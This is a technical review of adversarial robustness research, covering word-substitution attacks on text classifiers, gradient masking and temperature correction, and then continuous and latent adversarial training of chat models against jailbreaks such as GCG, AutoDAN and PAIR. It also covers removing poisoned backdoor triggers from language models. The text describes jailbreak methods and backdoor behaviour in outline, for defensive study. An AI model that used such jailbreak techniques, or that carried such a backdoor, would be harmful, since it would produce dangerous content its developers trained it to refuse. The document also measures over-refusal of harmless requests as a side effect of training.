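Few text classifiers come with a proof of robustness, so researchers usually attack a model and measure its accuracy under attack, which gives only an upper limit on its true robust accuracy.

### How attacks search and what limits them

Most attacks first rank the words of a text by their influence on the model's answer, then try replacements for the most influential ones. Checking every combination is rarely possible. Yoo and Qi (2021) point out in *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models* that a text of N words with M replacements each has (M + 1)^N − 1 altered versions, which is almost 10 million for ten words with four replacements each. Common attacks therefore change one word at a time and keep the change that most worsens the model's prediction.

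| Attack | What it changes | Source of the replacements |
|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | words | nearby words in a vector space |
| PWWS | words | WordNet, a database of synonyms |
| BAE, BERT-Attack | words | BERT's guesses for that position |
| DeepWordBug | characters | typos |
| TextBugger | words and characters | nearby words and typos |

Scores from different papers are hard to compare because attackers often work under different limits. Li, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Searching for an Effective Defender*, therefore tested eleven defences under one set of rules:

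- A sentence encoder turns the original and altered texts into vectors, and their cosine similarity must be at least 0.84.
- Each word has at most 50 possible replacements.
- The attacker may change at most 30% of the words in a news item from AG News and 10% of those in an IMDB review.
- The attacker may query the model at most 50 times per word of text, or about 10,400 times for an average review in their IMDB data.

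They reported accuracy under attack, the average number of queries, and the attack success rate, which is the share of attempted texts on which the attack changes a correct answer. If clean accuracy is 94.5% and accuracy under attack is 19.1%, the success rate is about 80%.

The similarity rule checks meaning only roughly. BERT's guesses fit the context but can reverse the meaning, as when "bad" replaces "good". A classifier that then correctly changes its label is counted as fooled, while one that wrongly keeps its label is counted as robust. Yoo and Qi suspect that this distorted their comparison of RoBERTa with BERT, in which RoBERTa withstood synonyms from a vector space better but seemed more vulnerable to replacements proposed by a language model.

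### The 2021 benchmark

The best defence in Li and colleagues' benchmark was FreeLB++, their own variant of FreeLB. The table shows part of their results for BERT. They measured accuracy under attack on 1,000 test texts per dataset.

| Training or defence | AG News, clean | AG News, TextFooler | AG News, BERT-Attack | IMDB, TextFooler | IMDB, BERT-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.5% | 19.1% | 27.2% | 10.3% | 5.8% |
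| Adding adversarial texts | 94.4% | 38.6% | 42.9% | 19.0% | 7.4% |
| PGD | 94.7% | 24.8% | 39.4% | 26.0% | 21.0% |
| FreeLB | 94.7% | 31.6% | 43.9% | 29.4% | 21.7% |
| TA-VAT | 94.8% | 31.0% | 45.0% | 28.2% | 19.2% |
| ASCC | 92.3% | 28.2% | 32.7% | 19.4% | 11.0% |
| SAFER | 94.3% | 31.8% | 39.3% | 39.5% | 38.5% |
| RanMASK | 91.7% | 37.9% | 49.5% | 22.0% | 36.0% |
| FreeLB++ | 95.1% | 51.5% | 41.8% | 45.3% | 39.9% |

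FreeLB++ ranked first in five of the six combinations of dataset and attack, including both with TextBugger. The exception was BERT-Attack on AG News, where it did worse than plain FreeLB. Its lead over SAFER under BERT-Attack on IMDB was small enough to be due to chance.

FreeLB++ removes FreeLB's limit on the length of the perturbation and takes more steps, 30 on AG News and 10 on IMDB. Even without that limit, t steps of length α can move the perturbation by at most tα. Li and colleagues attribute the improvement to the larger search region. When they raised the limit ε on AG News from 0.01 to 0.1 and then to 1, PGD's accuracy under TextFooler rose from 21.8% to 43.6% and then 45.2%. FreeLB's accuracy rose from 30.5% to 36.1% and then 45.8% at the same values of ε.

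Clean accuracy peaked at about five steps for both methods, while robustness peaked at 30 steps for FreeLB++ and ten for PGD. Robustness then declined for both, perhaps because the perturbed embeddings no longer resembled the original text. Choosing the number of steps by clean accuracy alone would give too few for the best robustness. The extra steps also take a lot of computation, since 30 steps of FreeLB require 30 full passes per batch.

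The benchmark's rules partly explain the ranking. ASCC and SAFER rely on synonym lists, and in earlier tests the defense and the attack had usually used the same list. Li and colleagues built the two lists from different word vectors. When the defense and the attack shared a list, accuracy under TextFooler on AG News rose from 31.8% to 46.6% for SAFER and from 28.2% to 39.0% for ASCC. Both still scored below FreeLB++, which doesn't need a synonym list.

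SAFER and RanMASK also combine predictions on many random versions of a text. SAFER's accuracy under TextFooler is 31.8% when it averages the class scores of these versions, and 78.6% when it reports the share of votes for each class. Li and colleagues think voting raises accuracy mostly by hindering the attack. If all 100 random versions vote "sports" and a word replacement brings many of them close to the boundary but none across it, the vote is still 100 to 0, so the attacker sees no progress and gives up on that word. The benchmark therefore used averaged class scores, which reveal such changes.

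### Training on real substitutions

Yoo and Qi's method, A2T ("Attacking to Training"), trains a model on altered texts instead of altered embeddings. Before each epoch, an attack generates adversarial texts equal in number to 20% of the training set. The model then trains on these and the original texts, and the two losses get equal weight.

To make its attack faster, A2T ranks words by the size of the loss gradient at their embeddings. This takes one forward and one backward pass, while TextFooler needs a forward pass for every word it deletes. A2T also checks similarity with a smaller network. A2T took 5,988 seconds to attack 1,000 IMDB reviews, compared with 17,268 for TextFooler.

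The table shows attack success rates against BERT before and after A2T training, so lower is better. In SNLI, the model judges whether one sentence follows from another.

| Attack | IMDB | MR (short film reviews) | Yelp | SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A2T's own | 42.9% → 12.7% | 20.9% → 13.2% | 25.4% → 11.5% | 53.3% → 15.6% |
| TextFooler | 85.0% → 66.0% | 91.6% → 90.6% | 55.9% → 57.9% | 97.5% → 92.2% |
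| PWWS | 87.5% → 70.9% | 82.1% → 80.4% | 67.9% → 65.4% | 98.5% → 97.5% |
| BAE | 60.5% → 46.7% | 52.6% → 51.5% | 37.8% → 34.4% | 76.7% → 75.9% |

The model became much more robust to the attack it trained on, but outside IMDB the other three attacks succeeded almost as often as before. Yoo and Qi also tested the trained model on adversarial texts that TextFooler had made to fool ordinary BERT. On IMDB, the trained model classified 94.0% of these texts correctly, but when TextFooler attacked it directly, the attack succeeded 66.0% of the time. Testing a model on adversarial texts made for another model can therefore greatly overstate its robustness.

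A2T raised BERT's clean accuracy on IMDB from 93.97% to 94.49%, whereas the substitution methods that Altinisik and colleagues tested lowered it. The source of the replacement words may matter, because clean accuracy fell to 93.05% when Yoo and Qi took them from BERT's predictions instead of a synonym space. They attribute the drop to replacements that change a text's meaning while its training label stays the same.

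### FAT's scores

Yang and colleagues' single-step method, FAT, produced some of the highest scores for embedding perturbations. The table shows BERT's accuracy under the TextFooler attack. Flooding-X is a defence that keeps the training loss from reaching zero.

| Dataset | Ordinary | PGD, 10 epochs | Flooding-X | FAT, 10 epochs | FAT, 30 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 24.5% | 26.3% | 40.5% | 37.8% | 70.8% |
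| AG News | 20.5% | 37.2% | 42.4% | 37.1% | 62.3% |
| QNLI | 5.3% | 28.1% | 27.9% | 29.1% | 48.3% |

With ten epochs of training, FAT did about as well as the older defences, and PGD came close to FAT on IMDB when both were trained for 30. These results support Yang and colleagues' view that much of FAT's robustness comes from its extra epochs.

The lead on BERT may also be overstated, because Yang and colleagues copied most of the competing scores from an earlier paper. The copied IMDB score for TA-VAT was 27.6%. On RoBERTa, where they ran every method themselves, TA-VAT scored 66.8% on IMDB and FAT scored 74.4%.

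Other attacks lowered the accuracy of FAT-trained BERT further. GBDA, which uses the model's gradients to search for altered texts, reduced it to 46.8% on IMDB, compared with 0.4% after ordinary training. Under MAYA, which also rephrases whole sentences, accuracy was 8.8% with FAT, 9.3% with Flooding-X and 4.3% with ordinary training, so neither defence helped much against paraphrase.

### When overconfidence looks like robustness

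An attack that ranks words by their effect on the model's probabilities fails if those probabilities barely change. Raina and colleagues showed how easily this form of gradient masking arises in text classifiers. Their main experiments used DeBERTa, a transformer similar to BERT, on short film reviews from Rotten Tomatoes.

They first produced the effect on purpose with the softmax temperature, T. The model divides every class score by T before applying the softmax. Because T is positive, this doesn't change which score is highest, so every answer stays the same. A very small T gives the highest-scoring class a probability near 1, and a very large T gives all the classes about the same probability.

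Suppose a film review has a score of 1.4 for the correct class and 0 for the other. Deleting one word lowers the score to 1.0, and deleting a different word lowers it to 0.6. At temperature T = 1, the probability of the correct class falls from 0.80 to 0.73 or 0.65, so the attacker can tell which word matters more. At T = 0.01, the scores become 140, 100 and 60, and 32-bit arithmetic rounds all three probabilities to 1, so the attacker can't tell the words apart from the probabilities.

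Raina and colleagues compared how attacks ranked words for the ordinary and overconfident versions of the same model. The average rank correlation was only 0.28 for PWWS and 0.29 for TextFooler, where 1 means identical rankings. With two classes, changing the temperature cannot reorder the words in exact arithmetic, so rounding probably explains much of the difference.

### Two kinds of gradient normalisation

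Overconfidence can also arise by accident. Raina and colleagues noticed it in models trained with DDi, Latorre and colleagues' method of combining several perturbations. They traced it to the weight update, where DDi divides the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights by its length. Removing this step lowered the model's average confidence on clean reviews from 99.97% to 96.98%. The common practice of shortening the weight gradient only when its length exceeds a threshold did not cause overconfidence either.

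FGM's formula also divides a gradient by its length, but it uses the gradient with respect to the embeddings, so it fixes the size of the perturbation and not the size of the weight update. Normalising the weight gradient probably causes overconfidence because a batch that the model already classifies confidently has a tiny gradient. Ordinary training would barely change the weights on such a batch, but normalisation scales its gradient up to the same length as any other, so training keeps pushing the class scores apart.

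To test this, the team added weight-gradient normalisation to ordinary training and to PGD training. The table shows accuracy under the PWWS attack before and after correcting for temperature. Clean accuracy was between 87.9% and 89.0% in every row.

| Model | Average confidence on clean reviews | Under PWWS | Under PWWS after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97.1% | 20.4% | 20.5% |
| FreeLB | – | 24.6% | 24.4% |
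| PGD | 97.6% | 26.7% | 26.7% |
| Ordinary, with a low temperature at test time | 99.98% | 59.3% | 20.5% |
| Ordinary, with weight-gradient normalisation | 99.96% | 53.0% | 21.4% |
| DDi | 99.97% | 61.1% | 23.1% |
| PGD, with weight-gradient normalisation | 99.96% | 64.5% | 25.2% |

The low-temperature model gives exactly the same answers as the ordinary one, so the same texts fool both, and its apparent gain of 39 points reflects no added robustness. The apparent gain was even larger on AG News, where lowering the temperature raised measured accuracy under PWWS from 42.3% to 88.2%.

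### Correcting the temperature

The correction sets the temperature to the value that gives the lowest average cross-entropy loss on labelled held-out texts. The attacker searches for adversarial texts on a copy of the model with this temperature, then tests them on the original. Because temperature does not change which label the model predicts, a text that fools the copy also fools the original.

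This correction works well for overconfident models but not for underconfident ones. When Raina and colleagues raised the temperature until average confidence was 50.00007%, accuracy under DeepWordBug rose from 20.1% to 32.2%, and the correction lowered it only to 31.5%. Searching for the temperature at which the attack does the most damage lowered accuracy to 22.0%. Because that search repeats the attack at many temperatures and is much slower, they recommend the simpler correction as the minimum for any robustness test.

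Adversarial texts made for the ordinary model are a poor substitute. Under PWWS, they left the DDi model with 50.0% accuracy, compared with 23.1% after the correction.

For PGD with weight-gradient normalisation, about 5 of the apparent 44 points remain after the correction, and even that gain depends on the attack. Compared with ordinary training, the corrected model does 5.6 points better under DeepWordBug and 2.3 points better under BAE, but no better under TextFooler. Results also vary by dataset. Without weight-gradient normalisation, PGD training raised accuracy under PWWS from 42.3% to 59.6% on AG News, but lowered it from 11.8% to 10.0% on a set of tweets labelled by emotion.

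Genuine robustness can rise even as apparent robustness falls. When DDi used seven PGD steps instead of three, uncorrected accuracy under the PWWS attack fell from 61.1% to 40.1%, while corrected accuracy rose from 23.1% to 31.2%.

FAT's scores need the same check, because some of its accuracy under attack may come from masking. Yang and colleagues report no temperature correction, and 30 epochs of training could make a classifier very confident.

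### A high temperature during training

Raina and colleagues also recommend training with a high temperature, T. Dividing the scores by a large T brings the class probabilities closer together, so the model has to learn scores that are much further apart to reach a low loss. On Rotten Tomatoes with T = 200, corrected accuracy under PWWS rose from 21.4% to 31.5%, and clean accuracy fell from 88.6% to 87.6%. These models used weight-gradient normalisation, which limited the loss of clean accuracy.

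Combining PGD with the high temperature also gave 31.5%, and FreeLB gave 30.0%. Embedding perturbations therefore did not improve on the simpler method for this dataset and attack.

The best temperature (T) varies between datasets. It was about 10 on MRPC, where T = 50 made the model less robust than ordinary training did. On the emotion dataset, T = 20 raised accuracy under PWWS by less than one percentage point. On the full AG News training set, T = 20 lowered accuracy under PWWS from 43.0% to 37.6%, although T = 10 helped when the model was trained on only 10,000 news items. Robustness peaked at similar temperatures under all four attacks, so developers can tune T with just one of them.

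It is unclear why the method works. Raina and colleagues suggest that widely separated scores are harder for an attacker to reverse. But multiplying every score by 100 also separates them without changing any answer, so the training must change something else as well.

### Ranking and reward models

*Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin, 2026) studies models that score texts instead of classifying them. Retrievers and rerankers score how relevant a passage is to a search query, and reward models score answers from a language model. An attack succeeds if an irrelevant passage ranks first or a rejected answer outscores the preferred one. This definition avoids much of the difficulty of checking that an edit preserved a text's meaning.

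The attacks could make up to 512 successive edits and succeeded against ordinary models more than 93% of the time. The team therefore also measured how many edits each attack needed, counting a failed attack as 512. The last column gives the share of cases in which inserting an unrelated sentence into a good text raised its score.

| Model and training | Edits needed: typos and simple word changes | Edits needed: gradient-guided swaps | Edits needed: swaps from a language model | Inserted sentence raised the score |
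|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reranker, ordinary | 122 | 62 | 88 | 21.1% |
| Reranker, PGD | 168 | 76 | 91 | 20.1% |
| Reranker, combined | 273 | 151 | 116 | 0.3% |
| Reward model, ordinary | 98 | 94 | 49 | 2.3% |
| Reward model, PGD | 148 | 123 | 66 | 2.0% |
| Reward model, combined | 276 | 272 | 83 | 0.03% |

Training with a single PGD step on the embeddings made edits moderately less effective but did little against inserted sentences. This fits the fact that the embedding ball contains no text with an insertion. "Combined" training adds examples with typos, gradient-guided swaps and inserted text to the PGD step. It gave the broadest protection.

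Larger models were not reliably more robust. Among three reward models with 1, 3 and 8 billion weights, the 3-billion-weight model generally withstood edits best, and attacks that inserted sentences succeeded more often as model size increased.

Robustness matters in reward models because language models trained with them can learn to exploit their mistakes. Tamber and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with each kind of reward model. A language model judge preferred the answers from the version trained with the robust reward model in 46.3% of comparisons and those from the other version in 42.6%, with the rest tied.

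### The same text in different tokens

An attacker can also change only how a text is split into tokens. Steger and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama model to answer multiple-choice questions about the letters in words. They then tested it on random splits and also searched for the most harmful ones. The splits found by the search reduced its accuracy from 94% to 6.1%.

Fine-tuning on randomly chosen splits, with no search for adversarial ones, raised accuracy under this attack to 69.6%. Choosing uniformly among all splits with a given number of pieces protected better against the search than an older method did. The older method divides one token into two at a time, so it can never produce "re", "vol" and "ution" from "revolution" if neither "revol" nor "volution" is in the vocabulary. These results come from questions with fixed answers, and questions about letters may be unusually sensitive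 to tokenisation.

### What a sound evaluation includes

A robustness score for a text classifier means little without the following:

- **The attacker's limits.** These include the permitted edits, the similarity threshold and the number of queries. Tamber and colleagues found that a small search budget makes adversarial training look much more effective than it is, so testers should increase the budget until accuracy stops falling.
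- **New attacks on the finished model.** At least one should differ from any attack used in training, and one should use the model's gradients.
- **Access to class scores.** Testers should correct the temperature and average the scores of an ensemble instead of counting votes.
- **A human check of altered texts.** Automatic similarity scores miss some changes of meaning.
- **Equal training time and repeated runs.** Otherwise extra epochs or a lucky starting point can look like a better method.

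## Continuous adversarial training of generative language models

A text classifier fails when it gives the wrong label, but a chat model can also fail by writing something it should refuse to, such as instructions for making a weapon. Developers train chat models to refuse, yet some prompts, known as jailbreaks, still get harmful answers. Since 2024, several teams have trained models to resist jailbreaks by perturbing embeddings or hidden states, an approach they call continuous adversarial training.

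### From a wrong label to a harmful answer

A generative model assigns a probability to a whole answer by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens, each given the prompt and the tokens before it. In *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024) train on harmful requests, each paired with a harmful answer and a safe one. The safe answer is always "Sorry, I can't do that".

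In a classifier, the adversary makes the correct label less likely. Making a refusal less likely might only produce nonsense, so here the adversary aims for the harmful answer:

δ\* = the δ in S with the highest log p(harmful answer | X + δ)

The outer step then has three losses, which the team calls toward, away and utility:

minimise over θ: E[ −log p(safe answer | X + δ\*) + log p(harmful answer | X + δ\*) ] + E[ −log p(ordinary answer | ordinary prompt) ]

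The toward loss makes the refusal more likely under attack, and the away loss makes the harmful answer less likely. The utility loss uses ordinary, unperturbed conversations. Without this loss, a model could reduce the other two by refusing every request.

This objective differs slightly from Mądry and colleagues' because δ\* maximises only the away loss. Suppose the model gives the refusal a probability of 0.5 and the harmful answer 0.3 under perturbation A, and 0.1 and 0.2 under perturbation B. The adversary chooses A because it makes the harmful answer more likely, but the sum of the toward and away losses is higher under B (0.69) than under A (−0.51). Danskin's theorem therefore justifies holding δ\* fixed when differentiating the away loss, but not the toward loss. Xhonneux and colleagues left a separate attack on the safe answer for future work because it would take more computation.

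### CAT and CAPO

Xhonneux and colleagues' first method, CAT, searches for δ with ten steps of projected gradient descent:

```
for each batch of harmful requests and ordinary conversations:
    X = embeddings of the harmful request
    δ = starting point in the allowed set
    repeat 10 times:
        g = gradient of log p(harmful answer | X + δ; θ) with respect to δ
        δ = δ + α · sign(g)
        shorten each token's part of δ to length ε if it is longer
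    δ       = constant(δ)
    toward  = −log p(safe answer | X + δ; θ)
    away    =  log p(harmful answer | X + δ; θ)
    utility = −log p(ordinary answer | ordinary prompt; θ)
    update θ to lower 0.5 · toward + 0.5 · away + utility
```

Each token has its own budget, ε, which the team sets relative to the average length of the model's embeddings. For Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B, ε is 0.05, or 5% of that length. The embeddings of unrelated tokens are much further apart than this, so any protection against real jailbreaks has to come from generalisation.

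The away loss has no minimum, because log p falls without limit as p approaches zero. In early experiments it dominated training, and the models stopped answering harmless requests. CAT therefore almost stops reducing the away loss once it falls below a cut-off, usually −5, and the toward loss below 0.5. (The published formula has its inequalities reversed, so it would weaken the gradient above the cut-offs instead.)

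CAPO, the second method, builds on preference training. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers and measures its progress against a frozen copy of the original model. CAPO uses a variant called IPO, which sets a target for that progress. Its search for δ is the same as CAT's, but the update is different:

```
h = [log p(safe answer | X + δ; θ)    − log p(safe answer | X; θ₀)]
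  − [log p(harmful answer | X + δ; θ) − log p(harmful answer | X; θ₀)]
update θ to lower (h − 1/(2β))²
```

Here θ₀ stands for the original weights. Suppose the original model finds the harmful answer twice as likely as the refusal. With β = 0.25, the target for h is 2, so under attack the refusal should become e²/2, or about 3.7, times as likely as the harmful answer. Going past the target raises the loss as much as falling short, and CAPO needs neither cut-offs nor ordinary conversations. (The published formula has a minus sign before the squared term, which would reward missing the target.)

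The original model sees the prompt without the perturbation. Xhonneux and colleagues found that perturbing its prompt too made training unstable.

### The cost of searching over text

CAT takes its three losses from R2D2, which Mantas Mazeika and colleagues introduced with the benchmark *HarmBench* (2024). R2D2 trains on real text, using GCG, a gradient-guided search over tokens, to find suffixes that make a harmful answer more likely. Xhonneux and colleagues counted the forward and backward passes that each method needs.

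| | R2D2 | CAT | CAPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes to find one adversarial example | 2,570 | 20 | 20 |
| Adversarial examples in training | 64,000 | 6,240 | 23,040 |
| Passes in the whole training | 165.6 million | 0.23 million | 0.55 million |

R2D2 needs 299 times as many passes as CAPO and 708 times as many as CAT. CAT needs fewer passes partly because it trains on a tenth as many adversarial examples as R2D2.

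The reduction in computing time is smaller in practice than these ratios suggest, because a graphics processor can test many candidate suffixes at once. Xhonneux and colleagues timed an R2D2 update at 1,568 seconds on one A100 processor. At that rate, 2,000 updates would take 871 processor-hours, but *HarmBench* reports 16 hours on eight A100s, or 128 processor-hours. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues, 2024) describes a related method that used over 700 times fewer passes than R2D2, but only about 36 times fewer processor-hours.

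### Does robustness carry over to text?

Xhonneux and colleagues tested their models on 40 harmful requests from HarmBench. The table shows how often three text attacks succeeded and how many of 40 simple harmless requests the model answered. Two of the attacks, AutoDAN and PAIR, rewrite prompts instead of adding a suffix.

| Model | GCG | AutoDAN | PAIR | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
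| Mistral-7B | 87.5% | 65.0% | 90.0% | 100% |
| Mistral-7B with CAT | 17.5% | 0% | 77.5% | 100% |
| Phi-3-Mini | 25.0% | 12.5% | 40.0% | 97.5% |
| Phi-3-Mini with CAT | 5.0% | 2.5% | 40.0% | 65.0% |
| Phi-3-Mini with CAPO | 0% | 0% | 0% | 90.0% |
| Gemma-2B | 70.0% | 12.5% | 27.5% | 100% |
| Gemma-2B with CAT | 5.0% | 5.0% | 15.0% | 100% |
| Gemma-2B with CAPO | 17.5% | 5.0% | 12.5% | 100% |

Robustness to perturbed embeddings therefore carried over to text, but unevenly. CAT did little or nothing against PAIR on Mistral and Phi-3.

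The perturbations were essential. Training Gemma with CAPO's loss but no perturbations lowered GCG's success rate by only 2.5 percentage points, compared with 52.5 points when the perturbations were computed in ten attack steps. Using one step instead of ten lowered it by 62.5 points. The difference between one step and ten is only four of the 40 requests, but it gives no evidence that a longer search helps.

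Xhonneux and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.99 between a model's loss under embedding attacks and its loss under GCG, and suggest using embedding attacks as a proxy because they need less compute. Judging by the p-value of 0.0075, they compared only about four models, all versions of Gemma. In another check, embedding attacks with no size limit broke every model, so gradient masking doesn't seem to explain the results.

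### Perturbing hidden states

Latent adversarial training perturbs the activations in a model's inner layers. *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* (2024), by Casper and colleagues, used it against failures that developers have no examples of. Deeper layers represent more abstract features than embeddings do. According to *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (2025), perturbing those layers may trigger a harmful behaviour for which nobody has found a prompt.

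Casper and colleagues' adversary was untargeted, so it only made the desired output less likely. Sheshadri and colleagues used an adversary that tried to elicit a specific harmful answer. It perturbs the residual stream, the vector for each token that every layer of a transformer reads and adds to. For jailbreaks, they perturbed four layers at once, each with its own L2 budget, and only at the prompt's tokens. Training with untargeted perturbations worked about as well as training with targeted ones against some attacks and much worse against others.

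The table shows results for Llama-3-8B. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of knowledge.

| Training | PAIR | GCG | Most successful of six attacks | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 8.9% | 19.7% | 48.8% | 63.8% |
| Refusal training | 14.3% | 3.9% | 14.3% | 63.9% |
| Refusal training with perturbed embeddings and hidden states | 3.3% | 0.9% | 6.8% | 61.3% |

These figures don't separate the effect of hidden states from that of embeddings. The team still found jailbreaks for the final model by trying prompts by hand.

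Perturbing hidden states had a clearer benefit against backdoors, which are harmful behaviours that poisoned training data ties to a secret phrase. Sheshadri and colleagues tried to remove known backdoors from five models without using the phrases. A separate model scored how harmless the answers were when the phrase was present. For one phrase, the score was −12.9 before training, −8.7 after DPO, and 2.7 after DPO with perturbed hidden states. DPO alone had little or no effect on most of the backdoors, but adding the perturbations greatly reduced all five.

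The method was less successful at removing knowledge permanently. After the team trained models to forget hazardous facts about biology and hacking, retraining on two examples recovered 74.7% of the lost test performance on average. When the team also perturbed the models' hidden states during the forgetting training, retraining still recovered 59.9%.

### Covering paraphrases

To cover paraphrases, which a ball around the original prompt mostly misses, *MixAT* (2025) has a language model paraphrase harmful requests and places the balls around the paraphrases:

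S = { x′ + δ : x′ is a paraphrase of the request and ‖δ‖₂ ≤ ε }

In each batch, training perturbs either the paraphrases or the original requests, chosen at random. A variant called DualAT alternates between unperturbed paraphrases and perturbed originals, so it never perturbs a paraphrase.

The next table shows results for Zephyr-7B on 40 harmful requests. In the third column, a request counts as a failure if any of seven attacks succeeded. XSTest contains harmless questions that resemble harmful ones.

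| Training | PAIR | GCG | Any of seven attacks | Simple harmless requests answered | XSTest questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 97.5% | 85.0% | 100% | 100% | 98.8% |
| R2D2 | 7.5% | 0% | 77.5% | 30.0% | 33.6% |
| CAT | 42.5% | 5.0% | 70.0% | 97.5% | 50.8% |
| Perturbed hidden states | 85.0% | 45.0% | 97.5% | 95.0% | 93.2% |
| Paraphrases only | 15.0% | 55.0% | 77.5% | 97.5% | 94.0% |
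| DualAT | 15.0% | 10.0% | 22.5% | 85.0% | 47.2% |
| MixAT | 0% | 12.5% | 15.0% | 97.5% | 74.0% |

R2D2 withstood GCG, the attack it was trained on, but remained vulnerable to paraphrased requests. Training only on paraphrases left models vulnerable to GCG instead. MixAT and DualAT combine paraphrases with continuous perturbations, which helped far more than using either alone, though MixAT beat DualAT by only three requests. Adding GCG suffixes to MixAT's training reduced the combined attack success rate to 7.5% but took eight times as much compute.

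The poor result for perturbed hidden states comes from the MixAT team's reproduction of the method. On Llama-3-8B, at least one attack succeeded on 67.5% of requests against the reproduction, compared with 40.0% against the model Sheshadri and colleagues released. Sheshadri and colleagues say the method is hard to tune and the choice of data, layers and budget matters greatly.

### Giving hard examples more weight

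Because robust risk is an average, a low value can hide a few requests on which the model is still very vulnerable. Zhang, Birrell and colleagues (2026), in *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*, therefore also let the adversary change the weights of the examples. The KL divergence between the new weights and equal weights may not exceed a limit η. Their method, WARDEN, replaces the average adversarial loss with

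minimum over λ ≥ 0 of: λη + (λ + κ) · log E[ exp(loss / (λ + κ)) ]

where κ is a constant that keeps the calculation stable. Each example gets a weight proportional to exp(loss / (λ + κ)). If three examples have losses of 0.1, 0.2 and 2.0 and λ + κ is 1, the third gets 76% of the weight. If λ + κ is 10, it gets only 38%, which is close to an equal share. Training either learns λ along with the model or recomputes it at each step.

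WARDEN can be added to CAT, CAPO or MixAT because it leaves the search for perturbations unchanged. On Mistral-7B, it lowered the average success rate of four attacks from 44.1% to 20.6% with CAPO and from 10.0% to about 5.7% with CAT. On Zephyr-7B with MixAT, the rate fell from 1.25% to zero, a difference of only two successes in 160 attempts.

Zhang and colleagues' four attacks were direct requests, human-written jailbreaks, AutoDAN and GCG. In MixAT's tests, CAT was already fairly strong against these but much weaker against PAIR and two other attacks that rephrase requests. Zhang and colleagues used none of those three, so their averages may understate how vulnerable the models remain.

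### Why embedding perturbations might protect against text

Theorists have studied this question with much simpler models. In *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks* (2025), Fu and colleagues considered how long the suffixes in adversarial training need to be. They proved an error bound for a linear transformer that grows with

√(length of the attack's suffix) / (length of the training suffix)

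Training on suffixes of a length proportional to √M is therefore enough to defend against suffixes of length M. If the attack's suffix becomes four times as long, the training suffix only needs to double. In experiments on real language models, attacks also succeeded more often when the ratio of the square root of the attack suffix's length to the training suffix's length was higher. The theorem leaves out constant factors, so it doesn't give an exact training length for any particular model.

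*Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (Fu and Wang, 2026) extended the analysis to perturbed embeddings. Each prompt is a list of N solved regression problems followed by an unsolved one. Each problem is a vector x with the answer w · x, where w is the same throughout a prompt but changes between prompts. The model has to predict the last answer from the solved problems. It multiplies each x by an embedding matrix W, then applies one attention layer without the softmax.

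During training, the adversary may move each solved problem's embedding by up to ε. At test time, it instead changes the last M solved problems before they reach the embedding matrix, each by up to ρ. This corresponds to an attack on the text itself. Fu and Wang couldn't solve the training problem exactly, so they minimised a simpler loss that is never below the true one. For the resulting model, they proved that

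robust risk ≤ O( (1 + Mρ²/N²) · Σσᵢ⁴ / (σ_min⁴ + ε⁴) ) + O(1)

The singular values σᵢ of W measure how much W stretches vectors in different directions, and σ_min is the smallest. O(·) omits constant factors. The theorem assumes that embeddings have no more dimensions than the inputs.

The table shows the fraction Σσᵢ⁴ / (σ_min⁴ + ε⁴) for two matrices with two singular values each.

| Singular values | ε = 0.5 | ε = 1 | ε = 2 |
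|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 0.5 | 128.5 | 15.1 | 1.0 |
| 1 and 1 | 1.9 | 1.0 | 0.12 |

A larger training budget lowers the bound, and so do singular values of similar size. Training on perturbed embeddings can therefore protect against changes to the input, at least in this model.

Even within its own setting, the theorem's bound can't distinguish a robust model from one whose output doesn't depend on its input. As ε grows, the trained model's predictions shrink towards zero. A model that always outputs zero is perfectly stable but useless, and the O(1) term hides its error.

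For language models, the theorem suggests a possible mechanism and a hypothesis to test. Fu and Wang compare their inputs to one-hot vectors, but their model has no nonlinear layers and predicts a single number, while a chat model writes an answer token by token and has to recognise which requests are harmful. The theorem is about regression and doesn't cover that judgement. It also can't show how often a jailbreak will succeed.

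### Tests on six models

Fu and Wang turned the result into a training method, ER-CAT, by adding a penalty to CAT's loss:

0.5 · Σ (σᵢ − average σ)²

They tested it with 100 harmful requests, attacking each five times. The table shows the success rates of two of the six attacks. Usefulness is how often a judge preferred the model's answers to those of an older OpenAI model. Each cell gives the results for the original model, CAT and ER-CAT, in that order.

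| Model | GCG | PAIR | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 84.6 / 12.6 / 16.4% | 64.4 / 7.8 / 16.0% | 76.9 / 36.7 / 65.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 74.6 / 7.4 / 7.6% | 56.0 / 12.2 / 16.2% | 91.0 / 15.8 / 29.1% |
| Llama-2-7B | 41.0 / 23.6 / 15.6% | 24.2 / 13.4 / 4.6% | 86.7 / 67.5 / 65.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11.2 / 3.4 / 2.4% | 41.8 / 5.0 / 3.8% | 86.0 / 45.7 / 29.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.2 / 20.6 / 16.8% | 46.2 / 15.2 / 13.6% | 91.1 / 77.1 / 74.1% |
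| Gemma-2B | 41.8 / 18.0 / 16.0% | 21.0 / 4.4 / 3.6% | 64.0 / 41.8 / 40.4% |

Fu and Wang conclude that ER-CAT offers a better balance between robustness and usefulness. Compared with CAT, it left Vicuna and Mistral more useful but slightly less robust, and it made Llama-2 more robust with little loss of usefulness. On Llama-3.1, however, usefulness fell by a further 16 points, while the gains in robustness were small and inconsistent.

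It is unclear whether the penalty caused these differences. Fu and Wang also reduced the weight of the adversarial loss from 0.5 in CAT to 0.1 in ER-CAT, which alone could explain the gains in usefulness. They report no run with the smaller adversarial weight and no penalty, and varying the penalty's weight between 0.2 and 1.0 had no consistent effect on Vicuna or Qwen.

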